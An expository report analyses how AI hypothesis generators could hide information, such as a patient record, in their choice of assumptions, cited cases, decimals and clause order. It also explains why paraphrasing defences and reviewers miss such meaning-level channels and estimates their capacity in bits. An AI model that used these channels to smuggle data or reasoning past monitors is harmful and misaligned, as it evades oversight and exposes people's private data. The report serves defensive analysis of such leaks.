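# Covert channels in the meaning of AI-written scientific hypotheses

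## What is a covert channel in the meaning of a hypothesis?

A covert channel is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. Computer scientists have studied such channels since the 1970s, at first in shared computers, where one program can signal to another by slowing the machine down. Text can also contain covert channels. Two reports that serve an ordinary reader equally well may differ in a synonym or an example, and a reader who knows the writer's code can get a message from the difference.

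Besides making a central claim, an AI system that writes a scientific hypothesis chooses which side assumptions to state, which cases to cite and how many decimals to give. A scientist might accept many combinations of these choices. If the system's choice among them depends on something it should not reveal, such as a patient record it has read, the hypothesis carries information about that record, even if every sentence is true, relevant and well supported. This is a covert channel in the meaning of the hypothesis. The acceptable versions differ in what they assert, so a faithful rewrite of the text preserves those differences.

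### Systems that write hypotheses

The main example is Scientist AI, which is designed to be highly capable but have no goals of its own. It comes from LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first version, from 2025, had two parts. A "world model" generated causal theories to explain a set of observations, and an "inference machine" used those theories to work out how probable an answer to a question was. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps a similar division of labour, in which an Explainer proposes statements in natural language and a Predictor gives them probabilities. *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the two parts the generator and the estimator, and this report uses those names from here on.

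The estimator gives the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Each statement is a sentence of ordinary language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. Training pushes the estimator towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed starting belief and a fixed set of data. No part of training rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers. The data also separate facts from reports of what people have said. For example, the estimator can learn from the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth" without treating Ptolemy's false claim as fact.

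When a direct answer would be unreliable, the generator proposes a small set of further statements relevant to the question, sometimes with a structure showing which statements depend on which others. The estimator assigns probabilities to these statements, draws truth values from those probabilities, and computes the probability of the original answer given those values. The final probability is the average over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues compare the proposed statements to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression would.

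The scaffold is the code around both parts. It releases an answer, withholds it, or first checks it with a guardrail, which is itself an estimator used for questions about harm. If releasing the answer would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm too far above what it would be if the answer were withheld, the system returns "no prediction" instead of a number.

When the system does answer, it can return the generator's statements with the number, as a record of the reasoning. The system has little choice over the number, because each question has one correct posterior probability and the released figure has a fixed number of binary digits. The statements are less constrained. They have to be relevant, and if the question involves somebody's claim, they have to include whether that claim is true, but many different sets of statements could meet both conditions. Fornasiere and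 colleagues also hold the generator to a lower safety standard than the estimator, reasoning that a neutral estimator evaluates whatever the generator proposes.

LawZero is still building Scientist AI, so examples of real output have to come from another system. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a working system from the Allen Institute for AI. A user asks for a theory on a topic. The system retrieves up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant findings from each into a common form, and has a language model write theories from them and then revise each one. In the paper's experiments, Theorizer produced 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers. Each theory contains one or more laws, and each law comes with a scope (the conditions under which it should hold) and a list of evidence.

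One of these theories concerns tutoring software. Its law holds that several simulated characters, such as a teacher and some classmates, engage students more than a single character does. The entry names two special cases, tasks built around assessment and learners with social anxiety, and cites five pieces of supporting evidence. Another author could have stated the same law but named one special case or four, or cited other studies, and the entry would still read like ordinary science writing. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pairs a hypothesis generator with a program that runs statistical tests. It notes that the space of testable hypotheses is combinatorially large, because researchers can refine, combine and qualify the same few ideas in so many ways. The paper treats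 this as a search problem, but it also means the generator has many choices that could carry a hidden message.

### The bill and the prison letter

The study of covert channels goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer running someone else's program on private data. Ordinary access controls can stop the program from reading any other data, but it is harder to stop it from passing the private data to the program's owner, and this is the confinement problem. Lampson's list of leaks includes crude ones, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open, and subtler ones. For example, the program can encode data in the bill for the service, because the owner must receive a copy. A strict format for bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. The program can also vary how much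 it computes and uses the disk, and a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in speed. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code can transmit the data reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

Like the bill, a hypothesis must reach a recipient, has legitimate content, and has a format that leaves choices open. Lampson's remedies also apply. Under the rule he called masking, the customer determines everything in the bill, using the seller's published specifications. Where that is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and bound the channel's capacity, the largest number of bits it can carry per use.

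Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than people do today, only for channels not intended for communication at all, such as the load on the machine. He classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, "covert channel" later came to include leaks through shared storage, while smuggling a message inside permitted content became known as "information hiding". A hypothesis, like the bill, is a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms, and smuggling a message inside one is information hiding in the later terms. The broad definition at the start of this section covers all of these cases.

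In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem, which concerns covert communication through letters rather than machines. Two accomplices in separate cells may write to each other only through the warden, who reads everything and suspects an escape plan. He lets the letters pass because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners accept that he reads their letters, but they insist on being able to tell genuine letters from forged ones, so each message carries extra digits used to verify its origin.

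The prisoners can hide a message in those digits. As Simmons later put it in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a message with *r* bits of authentication can give up a smaller number, *l*, to a hidden message. This leaves *r* − *l* bits of protection against forgery and does not change the open text. With *r* = 20 and *l* = 5, the prisoners gain five secret bits per letter, but a forger's chance of guessing correctly rises from about one in a million to about one in 33,000. Under reasonable conditions, detecting that the hidden message exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. Reviewers of AI-written hypotheses face the same problem as the warden, who can read every word of a letter, correctly understand its open text as innocent, and still miss the hidden message.

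### Where a text can hide information

Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) sorts text steganography by where the hidden signal sits. Structural channels use layout or character encoding, such as whether a list has numbers or dashes, which makes no difference to the reader. Syntactic channels use the choice of words or sentence form without changing the meaning, such as "big" in one place and "large" in another. Semantic channels use the content. For example, two accurate summaries of the same loan application can differ in whether they mention the applicant's years in the job or monthly expenses.

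Structural and syntactic channels both depend on how something is expressed, so this report calls them "wording-level channels". It uses "meaning-level channel" for what Anwar and colleagues call a semantic channel. The distinction matters in practice because paraphrasing works on the wording. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* that paraphrasing removed most of the hidden bits in their tests.

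Older literature uses the same terms differently. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (2011) classifies synonym swapping as a "semantic method" and extra spaces between words as a "syntactic method", so each label is one step away from where the 2026 scheme puts it. A claim that a defence defeats "semantic" steganography may therefore apply only to synonym swapping.

In a meaning-level channel, each statement can mean exactly what it appears to mean. The information lies in the generator's choice of that statement over others that would have done as well. This also differs from a statement with a secret second meaning, a possibility Bengio and colleagues discuss for Scientist AI, where the estimator might come to interpret a proposed statement differently from its plain sense. They expect training to discourage this, because the same statement has to fit with paraphrases,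 translations, measurements and contradictions across the whole body of data, and a deviant reading would rarely fit them all. The argument is reasonable, but it does not apply to meaning-level channels, because they do not need a deviant reading to carry information.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information sent through such channels is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin lands heads. In general, one of *n* equally likely outcomes gives log₂ *n* bits, so a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. When independent outcomes are combined, their bits add because the numbers of possibilities multiply, so a red die and a blue die thrown together have 36 outcomes and give about 5.17 bits.

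Entropy extends the measure to outcomes that are not equally likely. It is the average information per outcome:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads gives 0.15 bits of information and tails, which is less likely, gives 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the coin's entropy. It is 0.47 bits, less than half the figure for a fair coin. The entropy of a choice limits how much the choice can convey, so a predictable writer's choices can convey little.

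How much a choice does convey about some other matter is its mutual information with that matter, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Somebody rolls a die out of sight and reports only whether the number is even. Three possibilities remain, so the uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, and the report conveys 1 bit of information about the roll. If the reporter gets it wrong at random one time in ten, the report conveys 0.53 bits. If the reporter ignores the die and tosses a coin to decide what to report, it conveys zero bits about the roll, although the report is as unpredictable as before. Likewise, a hypothesis whose text is full of arbitrary choices has high entropy, but it reveals a secret only if those choices depend on the secret.

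The same report can also inform one listener but not another. Suppose the reporter and a friend share a private list of coin tosses, and the reporter reverses the answer wherever the list shows tails. The friend can undo the reversals and recover the full bit. Anyone without the list hears "even" and "odd" equally often whatever the die shows, and so learns nothing about the roll.

### Who could read it

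The friend with the list is the receiver, meaning whoever or whatever can read the hidden information. Anwar and colleagues contrast the receiver with a "Sentinel", a trusted reader of comparable ability who does not know the code and for whom the hidden part is useless. The receiver might be a person who tampered with the generator during development, another AI system that takes hypotheses as input, or the same model at a later moment. In most of their experiments, Anwar and colleagues treat a language model as communicating with itself, because it writes out its reasoning and then uses that text to produce its answer. A later copy of a generator is also a natural candidate, because two copies can share associations without anyone having agreed on them.

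In Scientist AI, the estimator could also be a receiver. It reads every statement the generator proposes, and those statements help shape it during training. The design limits the possibilities in part by having the estimator keep no state from one question to the next. Lampson required the same of confined programs, because a program with memory could store data and hand it over on a later call. However, Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the observed consequences of released answers in the data for a later training run, so a published hypothesis could still reach a successor system indirectly.

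A channel can exist without a receiver. A shared computer in 1973 had a channel through its load whether or not any program exploited it. Likewise, the capacity of a channel in a text depends on which versions of the text are acceptable. Millen points out that covert channels in computers are awkward to exploit, because an attacker has to plant a program, have it find and encode the sensitive data, and keep a cooperating receiver running at the same time, all without setting off an alarm. Whether anybody had tried was not publicly known for many years, until Bob Morris told a workshop that somebody had. Capacity is useful to somebody who wants to limit a channel because it bounds every use, including use by receivers that nobody has thought of.

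### The lake example

An invented hypothesis makes these choices concrete. Asked why the lakes in a farming region turn green in summer, a generator proposes that phosphorus from farms drives the algal blooms. That core claim stays fixed. Around it the generator has several free choices, features it can vary without making the hypothesis unacceptable:

- It can state or omit each of eight auxiliary assumptions, which are side assumptions that accompany a theory's core claim. One might be that sewage adds little phosphorus, another that summer temperatures stay within their usual range.
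- It names three lakes as illustrations, out of 20 that would serve. Only the selection counts, since the names always appear in alphabetical order.
- It gives a rate between 0 and 1 to four decimals, for example 0.3127, for the share of the phosphorus on the fields that reaches the water.
- It puts the five clauses of the hypothesis in any order.

The assumptions, the lakes and the rate are all part of the meaning. Assuming that sewage is negligible adds a claim to the hypothesis, and a rate of 0.3127 is different from a rate of 0.3128. The order of the clauses is a borderline case. Reordering independent claims doesn't change their meaning, so strictly their order is part of the wording, but an editor who rewrites a text clause by clause will usually keep the order.

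A lake scientist who reviewed one version would check the assumptions, look up the three lakes and compare the rate with measurements. If everything held up, the scientist would have little reason to ask why the hypothesis named these lakes and not three others. An honest generator also has to choose three lakes, so making a choice is not suspicious in itself. The example also starts from the most permissive case, in which every combination is acceptable whatever the data show.

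## Why does paraphrasing leave these channels open?

An obvious defence against hidden messages in text is to paraphrase the text before anyone else reads it. The paraphraser is a person or language model that does not know the code. How much of a message this removes depends on how much of the text's entropy is in its meaning and how much is in its wording.

### Meaning and wording

Call the generator's text Z. A meaning class is the set of all texts that say the same thing. Every text belongs to exactly one class, C, so the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

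H(Z) = H(C) + H(Z|C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the text's meaning, and H(Z|C) is the uncertainty about its wording once the meaning is known. Suppose a generator can state or omit each of two assumptions, and its sentences contain three places where either of two synonyms would do. If it makes each of these five choices by a fair coin toss, 32 texts are equally likely and H(Z) is 5 bits. Two of those bits are H(C), because there are four possible sets of assumptions. The other three are H(Z|C), because each set can be worded in eight ways.

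A perfect paraphraser reads Z, works out C, and writes a new text, Z′, by choosing a wording of C without regard to the original wording. If M is the secret message, the information that the original text carries about it splits in the same way:

I(M;Z) = I(M;C) + I(M;Z|C)

The paraphraser removes I(M;Z|C), the part that depends on the wording. This part is at most H(Z|C), which is 3 bits in the example. The paraphraser doesn't change I(M;C), because a receiver can work out the meaning from the new text as easily as from the old one. After paraphrasing, therefore, I(M;Z′) = I(M;C). A second perfect paraphraser would make no difference, since the first has already removed the part that depends on the wording.

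A code can also combine meaning and wording, so that the receiver must compare an assumption with a synonym to recover a bit. Paraphrasing destroys that message too, because a message survives only if the receiver can read it from the meaning alone.

### When the paraphraser makes mistakes

Real paraphrasers fall short of this ideal because they often keep some of the original wording, which leaves part of the wording-level channel open. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol et al., 2025) tested attacks meant to erase a signal through a long series of small edits, and found that every edited text kept traces of its original.

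Paraphrasers also change the meaning by accident, which adds noise to a meaning-level channel. Suppose the generator states a particular assumption half the time, and the paraphraser wrongly drops or inserts it one time in 20. The receiver then gets about 0.71 bits from that assumption instead of 1. These errors harm the honest reader more than the receiver. If a hypothesis has eight such optional assumptions, about a third of the rewritten versions will contain at least one error. Some defences change the meaning deliberately, which goes beyond paraphrasing.

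### The early tests

Roger and Greenblatt made an influential case for paraphrasing in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They worried that a model might hide reasoning steps in its text and use them later, and they showed that a model could learn a simple version of this through training. To test defences, they hid random bits in a model's answers, had another model paraphrase the answers, and measured how much a decoder could still recover.

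They tried six schemes on 256 general requests and 254 mathematics problems. Two came from research on watermarks, which are hidden signals that let anyone with the key check which model wrote a text. The other four relied on instructions to the model. In most tests GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them, because a paraphraser that could read the hidden message might pass it on. In a stricter version, the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

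Before paraphrasing, some schemes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing reduced performance only slightly on the mathematics problems, but it lowered the answer-quality score on the general requests by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that hidden reasoning at 3 bits per kilobyte would be mostly useless to a model.

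Paraphrasing looked sufficient partly because most of the schemes hid their messages in word choice, stock opening phrases or details irrelevant to the question. A paraphraser can change the wording and delete those details without harming the answer. None of the schemes was built around a choice between relevant statements that would serve equally well, although much of the freedom in writing a hypothesis lies in such choices. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore does not cover meaning-level channels of that kind.

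Roger and Greenblatt noted that a paraphraser might be unable to remove information from the choice of an example, or from the order of two steps when it cannot tell whether the order matters. They explained that the paraphraser has to be weaker than the generator, so it might not be able to write a good answer around a different example. They also doubted whether their results would carry over to scientific papers. The entropy split gives a more basic reason why information in the choice of an example survives. Replacing the example changes what the text says, so any faithful paraphraser, however capable, has to keep it.

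### Six channels in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues compared wording-level and meaning-level channels. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and, in a separate step, to accept or reject each applicant from the summary alone. In their synthetic data, the correct decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summary did not mention. The applicant's finances predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so if the model did much better than that, it had to be getting the nationality from a hidden signal in the summary.

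There were six such signals, two for each of the three types of steganography. Both paraphrasers were the same language model with different instructions. The mild one had to keep every detail and standardise the style. The aggressive one had to disrupt the formatting, vocabulary, sentence structure and character encoding while preserving the content. For each channel, each paraphraser rewrote 1,000 summaries that the model had not seen in training. The table gives the share of decisions the receiver got right. Guessing would score about 0.5.

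| What carried the signal | Type | Original | Mild rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals or lower case in headings | Structural | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Numbers or dashes in lists | Structural | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Choice between two near-synonyms | Syntactic | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Active or passive voice | Syntactic | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Which risks the summary raised | Semantic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
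| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Semantic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mild paraphraser closed only one of the four wording-level channels, the one that used active and passive voice. The aggressive paraphraser weakened all four but barely affected the two semantic channels. In the channel based on favourable and unfavourable readings, 83% of the adjacent word pairs in the aggressive rewrites were new, but the receiver still scored 1.00.

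The aggressive paraphraser may have removed less information from the wording than it appears from the table. A score of 0.38 is worse than guessing, possibly because rewriting shifted the vocabulary in a consistent direction instead of scrambling it. The receiver was trained only on the original summaries, and one trained on rewritten summaries might have recovered more.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the content. Anwar and colleagues had a language model compare 600 rewritten summaries with their originals. It judged the content worse in 16% of them, compared with 3% for the mild paraphraser. In one case annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, and in another 12 years became "a decade and a half". Vaguer language also hid high expenses and other warning signs. As a result, a separate model's accuracy on applicants it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59% on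 summaries that contained no hidden signal. In a scientific hypothesis, mistaking a monthly rate for an annual one would make it wrong by a factor of 12.

The experiment is only a partial guide to scientific hypotheses. Each summary carried a single bit, so the results do not show how much more could have passed. Anwar and colleagues also planted the channels through training, and they caution that a channel a model developed on its own might be noisier and easier to disrupt. A fact-checker could have caught one of the semantic channels because it raised risks that the application never mentioned, but fact-checking would not catch a channel that relies on choosing between true statements. The main result is still likely to generalise, because the entropy argument predicts it for any faithful paraphraser. The experiment also shows that a channel can survive even when the paraphraser damages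 one summary in six.

Research on watermarks has found a similar pattern. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that one paraphrasing method removes nearly 100% of watermarks that depend on individual words, while watermarks tied to the text's meaning survive paraphrasing.

### What an editor would change in the lake hypothesis

In the lake hypothesis, the generator was free to choose the assumptions, the three lakes, the rate and the order of the clauses. The choice of lakes is probably the hardest for a paraphraser to change. Lake names rarely have synonyms, and an editor who replaced one lake with another would be citing different evidence. The main risk to this channel is that an editor shortens the list to "several lakes in the region".

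The assumptions survive paraphrasing nearly as well. An editor might turn "sewage adds little phosphorus" into "most of the phosphorus comes from sources other than sewage", which is a weaker claim, but a receiver who only needs to know whether the hypothesis mentions sewage would still get the same information. An assumption is more likely to disappear if the editor keeps only what seems relevant, as the stricter paraphraser did in the 2023 tests.

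Paraphrasing is more likely to change the rate. An editor might turn 0.3127 into "about 31%", much as the aggressive paraphraser turned $11,457 into "more than $11,000". Rounding removes the information in the last digits but keeps what is in the leading ones. Strictly speaking, the rounded figure is a different and vaguer claim, so a paraphraser told to keep every detail should leave the number unchanged.

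Clause order is the weakest of the four channels because some paraphrasers routinely change it. Krishna, Song and colleagues built one called DIPPER (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). They trained it on different English translations of the same novels, shuffling the sentences of one translation so that the model learned to rearrange content as well as reword it. DIPPER has separate controls for how much the vocabulary and the order change. In one test, heavy rewording cut a watermark's detection rate from 100% to 69%, and adding heavy reordering cut it to 57%. The order control could also be used to disrupt a message hidden in clause order, although clauses that build on one another have to stay in sequence.

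Reordering leaves the content of each clause unchanged. *SAMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks that withstand paraphrasing, identifies the meaning of each unit of text as the feature most likely to survive when a paraphraser rewrites and rearranges a whole paragraph. Krishna and colleagues relied on the same fact to detect paraphrased machine writing. They stored 15 million machine-written texts and compared new texts with them by meaning. This caught 97% of DIPPER's paraphrases of book passages and 80% of those of Wikipedia-style text, while wrongly flagging 1% of human writing. Much of the match probably came from the topic, which the user's prompt largely fixes, but the result still shows how much content remains after a paraphraser has defeated other detectors.

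### Who decides what counts as the same meaning?

The entropy split assumes that every text has already been sorted into a meaning class, but in practice researchers use approximate tests. Krishna and colleagues accepted a paraphrase if a similarity model scored it above 0.76, the average for human translations of the same paragraph. Unrelated paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. That standard suits novels but is too loose for hypotheses. A version of the lake hypothesis with one lake replaced, or with a rate of 0.3128 instead of 0.3127, would probably pass easily, although it makes a different claim.

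Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, make this dependence explicit in a measure they call semantic entropy. It takes two independent outputs, X and X′, that a model produces for the same prompt, and a threshold, ε, for how far apart two outputs must be to count as different:

H_sem = −log Pr[distance(X, X′) ≤ ε]

If one pair of outputs in 16 falls within the threshold, the semantic entropy is 4 bits. The entropy is high when the threshold is tiny, because almost any two outputs count as different, and it falls as the threshold grows and only substantial differences count. H(C) is a different measure, but it also depends on which differences we decide to count. Using finer classes moves entropy from the wording to the meaning without changing the total.

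A language model may respond differently to two sentences that a human editor might consider equivalent, such as "sewage adds little phosphorus" and "sewage contributes only a minor share of the phosphorus". That difference can carry a message past a paraphraser that notices and preserves it. If the paraphraser instead treats the sentences as interchangeable and picks one without regard to the original, the message is lost, however perceptive the receiver is.

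Paraphrasing with a close relative of the generator is therefore risky, because it may preserve the same fine distinctions. In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked other models to extract a secret from it. Models from the GPT-4.1 family without this training did better than GPT-5 models, perhaps because they shared tendencies with the model that wrote the reasoning, although stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the result.

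A paraphraser that draws coarser distinctions scrambles fine signals, but it also loses differences that matter to the science, as when "12 years" became "a decade and a half". Roger and Greenblatt warned that paraphrasing may lose too much of what made the original useful if the best generators become much more capable than any model that can be trusted to paraphrase them.

### Impossibility theorems for watermarks

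A watermark is a covert channel with a benign purpose, and a 2025 theorem comes close to showing that watermarks cannot survive paraphrasing. *Fragile by Design*, by Falahati and Golab, models watermarking as a game against a paraphraser and proves that, under idealised conditions, no watermark can be both robust and imperceptible. It also describes a trade-off between how well a watermark survives and how much it distorts the meaning of the text.

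The theorem concerns paraphrasing that removes a watermark without changing the meaning. A signal that lies only in the wording cannot survive a perfect paraphraser, so a robust signal has to affect what the text says. This is a defect in an ordinary watermark, because it pushes the model away from the answer it would otherwise have given. But a hypothesis generator has many acceptable versions of a hypothesis, so a message in its choice of lakes can survive paraphrasing and still go unnoticed. Yossef and colleagues have built an image watermark on the same general principle, and it survives many edits that preserve the content.

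In an earlier paper, *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks*, Sato, Takezawa and colleagues (2023) prove that a single editing procedure can erase any reliable watermark without knowing the key and with little loss of quality. Their proof explicitly assumes that the watermark hardly changes the meaning of the text. They give a counterexample showing that the theorem fails without this assumption. It has two questions, each with its own correct answer, and a third answer that is correct for both. A model signals by giving the shared answer. An editor who sees only that answer cannot safely replace it, because each of the other two is wrong for one of the questions.

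A reviewer of scientific hypotheses usually knows the question, so they could remove the signal by substituting another suitable hypothesis, but the generator's hypothesis would then be lost. Sato and colleagues expect watermarks that resist erasure to be more feasible for essays, which can be good in many different ways, than for translations, where the correct answers are usually similar. Hypotheses resemble essays in this respect, since one question can have many different good hypotheses.

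Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved another impossibility result, which does not require the editor to preserve the meaning. Their attack changes a text in many small steps and checks only that its quality does not drop. It could in principle disrupt a meaning-level channel by replacing the three lakes with three others. However, the result would be a hypothesis that the generator never proposed, and any probability the estimator had given to the original would not apply to it.

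## How many bits can one hypothesis carry?

A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a hypothesis, so the amount of hidden information that can survive paraphrasing depends on how many meanings the generator can choose from. If the generator can choose any of *n* acceptable hypotheses with different meanings, its choice can carry up to log₂ *n* bits.

### Counting the free choices

Each of the four free choices in the lake hypothesis has its own formula.

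| Free choice | Number of options | Bits | Lake hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or omit each of *m* assumptions | 2ᵐ | *m* | 256 options, 8 bits |
| Name *k* cases out of *N* | C(*N*,*k*) | log₂ C(*N*,*k*) | 1,140 options, 10.2 bits |
| Give a number between 0 and 1 to *d* decimals | 10ᵈ | *d* log₂ 10 | 10,000 options, 13.3 bits |
| Put *n* clauses in any order | *n*! | log₂ *n*! | 120 options, 6.9 bits |

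The assumptions work like a row of switches. Each one doubles the number of combinations and so adds one bit.

C(*N*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* lakes from *N* when their order doesn't matter. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to name three of 20 lakes in order, and each set of three can be ordered in six ways, which leaves 1,140 sets. The three names carry 10.2 bits in alphabetical order, but would carry 12.7 bits if the generator could also choose their order. Naming more lakes also raises the capacity, up to 17.5 bits for ten of the 20 lakes in alphabetical order.

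A decimal digit has ten possible values, so it carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. One extra decimal in the rate therefore carries more bits than three optional assumptions, although a reader would hardly notice it. The five clauses have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. The number of orders grows quickly as clauses are added, and the order of ten clauses would carry 21.8 bits.

Together the four choices give 256 × 1,140 × 10,000 × 120 versions, or about 350 billion, which is 38.35 bits. It takes 33 bits to single out one person among the roughly 8 billion alive, so one lake hypothesis could identify the patient whose record the generator had read, with five bits to spare. An editor who shuffled the clauses would remove 6.9 bits and leave 31.4, which is slightly too few to single out one person worldwide but enough within any single country.

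### When do the parts add up?

Adding the bits is the same as multiplying the numbers of options, and this is correct only if every option for one feature can go with every option for the others. Otherwise the total is smaller than the sum. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), proved the general rule for two choices *x* and *y*:

H(x,y) = H(x) + H(y|x) ≤ H(x) + H(y)

The second choice adds only the uncertainty that remains once the first is known. The joint entropy of the two therefore equals the sum of their separate entropies only when the choices are independent.

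If two of the eight assumptions contradict each other, no acceptable hypothesis can state both. The pair then has three possible states instead of four and carries 1.58 bits instead of 2, which lowers the total to 37.9 bits. If one clause has to come before another, only 60 of the 120 orders are possible, and the total falls by one bit.

A link between the lakes and the rate would reduce the total by more. Suppose the rate has to agree with published measurements from the three named lakes, and any given set of lakes leaves 100 acceptable rates. Someone who looked at many hypotheses might still see all 10,000 rates and count 13.3 bits for them. But a receiver who already knows the lakes can learn only log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, from the rate, which brings the total to 31.7 bits.

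Forbidding some combinations often reduces capacity less than one might expect. In Shannon's example, a telegraph code in which a space may not follow another space, the capacity is 0.539 bits per unit of time, and it would be about 0.60 without the rule. Likewise, ruling out 99% of a hypothesis's versions removes only 6.6 bits. To bring the lake hypothesis down from 38.3 bits to 10, a reviewer would have to reject all but one version in about 340 million. The data can rule out many versions at once, which the count of 38.3 bits does not account for.

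Some versions of a hypothesis are acceptable but unusual, so a generator that used them often would attract attention. Suppose honest authors state each of the eight assumptions nine times in ten. A generator that kept to this rate could encode only 0.47 bits per assumption, the entropy of a 90/10 choice, or 3.8 bits across all eight. It could still send 8 bits in a single hypothesis, but doing so regularly would mean omitting about half the usual assumptions, and that pattern would become noticeable over time.

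### Capacity

The count gives the capacity of the channel in the simplest case. In general, let X be the version that the generator writes and Y the version that the receiver reads. The capacity is the largest mutual information between them, over every set of probabilities with which the generator might choose its versions:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all p(x)

The acceptable versions and the noise stay fixed while the generator's habits vary. If nothing changes the text on its way to the receiver, Y equals X, and the mutual information is the entropy of X. Shannon showed that the entropy of *n* options is at most log₂ *n*, which it reaches when all are equally likely. Without noise, therefore, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable versions.

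Noise lowers the number of bits a hypothesis can carry. For example, a paraphraser that gets each of eight assumptions wrong one time in 20 cuts their combined capacity from 8 bits to 5.7. This is an average over repeated use of the channel, so the generator would have to spread a message over many hypotheses to send it at close to this rate with few errors.

Capacity is only an upper limit on the leak, and the size of the secret sets another. If the secret is the answer to one yes-or-no question, the generator can leak at most one bit.

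### How much does one guess improve?

Mutual information can give a misleading picture of the danger to a particular secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that it is an average, which suits a channel in repeated use but not an attacker who sees a single output. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), proposed a measure for the second situation. It starts from the chance that somebody guesses the secret M correctly in one try, which Smith called the vulnerability. Before the receiver sees anything, the best guess is the most probable value:

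V(M) = max P(m)

After reading the text Z, the receiver guesses the most probable value given that text. V(M|Z) is the chance of being right, averaged over the texts that might appear. The min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement:

leakage = log₂ [V(M|Z) / V(M)]

If a text leaks one bit of min-entropy, it doubles the chance of a correct guess, and ten bits multiply that chance by 1,024. Min-entropy is log₂(1/V), where V is the chance of a correct guess, and it never exceeds the Shannon entropy.

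Smith illustrated the difference with two short programs, which can be recast as hypothesis generators. Suppose the secret is a patient record's number, one of 65,536 equally likely values, so it takes 16 bits to specify. If the number is divisible by eight, the first generator writes a version of the hypothesis that identifies the record. Otherwise, it writes the same standard version. The second generator always reveals the last three binary digits of the number and nothing else.

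| | Identifies one record in eight | Always reveals three digits |
|---|---|---|
| Different versions written | 8,193 | 8 |
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13.0 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of a correct guess | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 8,192 |

The second generator leaks more as measured by mutual information, but a receiver who reads the first generator's hypothesis is about 1,000 times as likely to name the right record as one who reads the second's. Mutual information is an average, and the first generator scores low because it reveals almost nothing seven times out of eight, even though it leaks a lot in the eighth case.

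The min-entropy figures in the table are simply the logarithms of the numbers of versions. This holds whenever the secret is uniform, meaning that all its values are equally likely, and the generator is deterministic, meaning that each secret always produces the same text. Suppose the secret has *n* possible values, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/*n*. Each version comes from a group of one or more secrets. A receiver who sees that version can do no better than to name one member of the group, and will be right for that member and wrong for the others. There is thus exactly one successful guess for each version. With |Z| versions, the receiver succeeds for |Z| of the *n* secrets:

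V(M|Z) = |Z| / *n*

Dividing by 1/*n* leaves |Z|, so the leakage is log₂ |Z|. The groups don't have to be equal in size, which is why the first generator's leakage is so high. Smith also noticed that log₂ |Z| is the Shannon capacity of such a generator, but was unsure whether this was more than a coincidence. The match is convenient for anyone limiting a channel, because a single count of versions bounds both measures.

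Min-entropy leakage and mutual information no longer agree when there is noise. For example, a one-bit secret might decide whether the hypothesis mentions sewage, and a paraphraser might get this wrong one time in 20. Reading the paraphrase then raises the chance of guessing the secret from 0.5 to 0.95, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.9, or 0.93 bits, while the mutual information is only 0.71 bits. Randomness still cannot raise min-entropy leakage above the logarithm of the number of possible versions.

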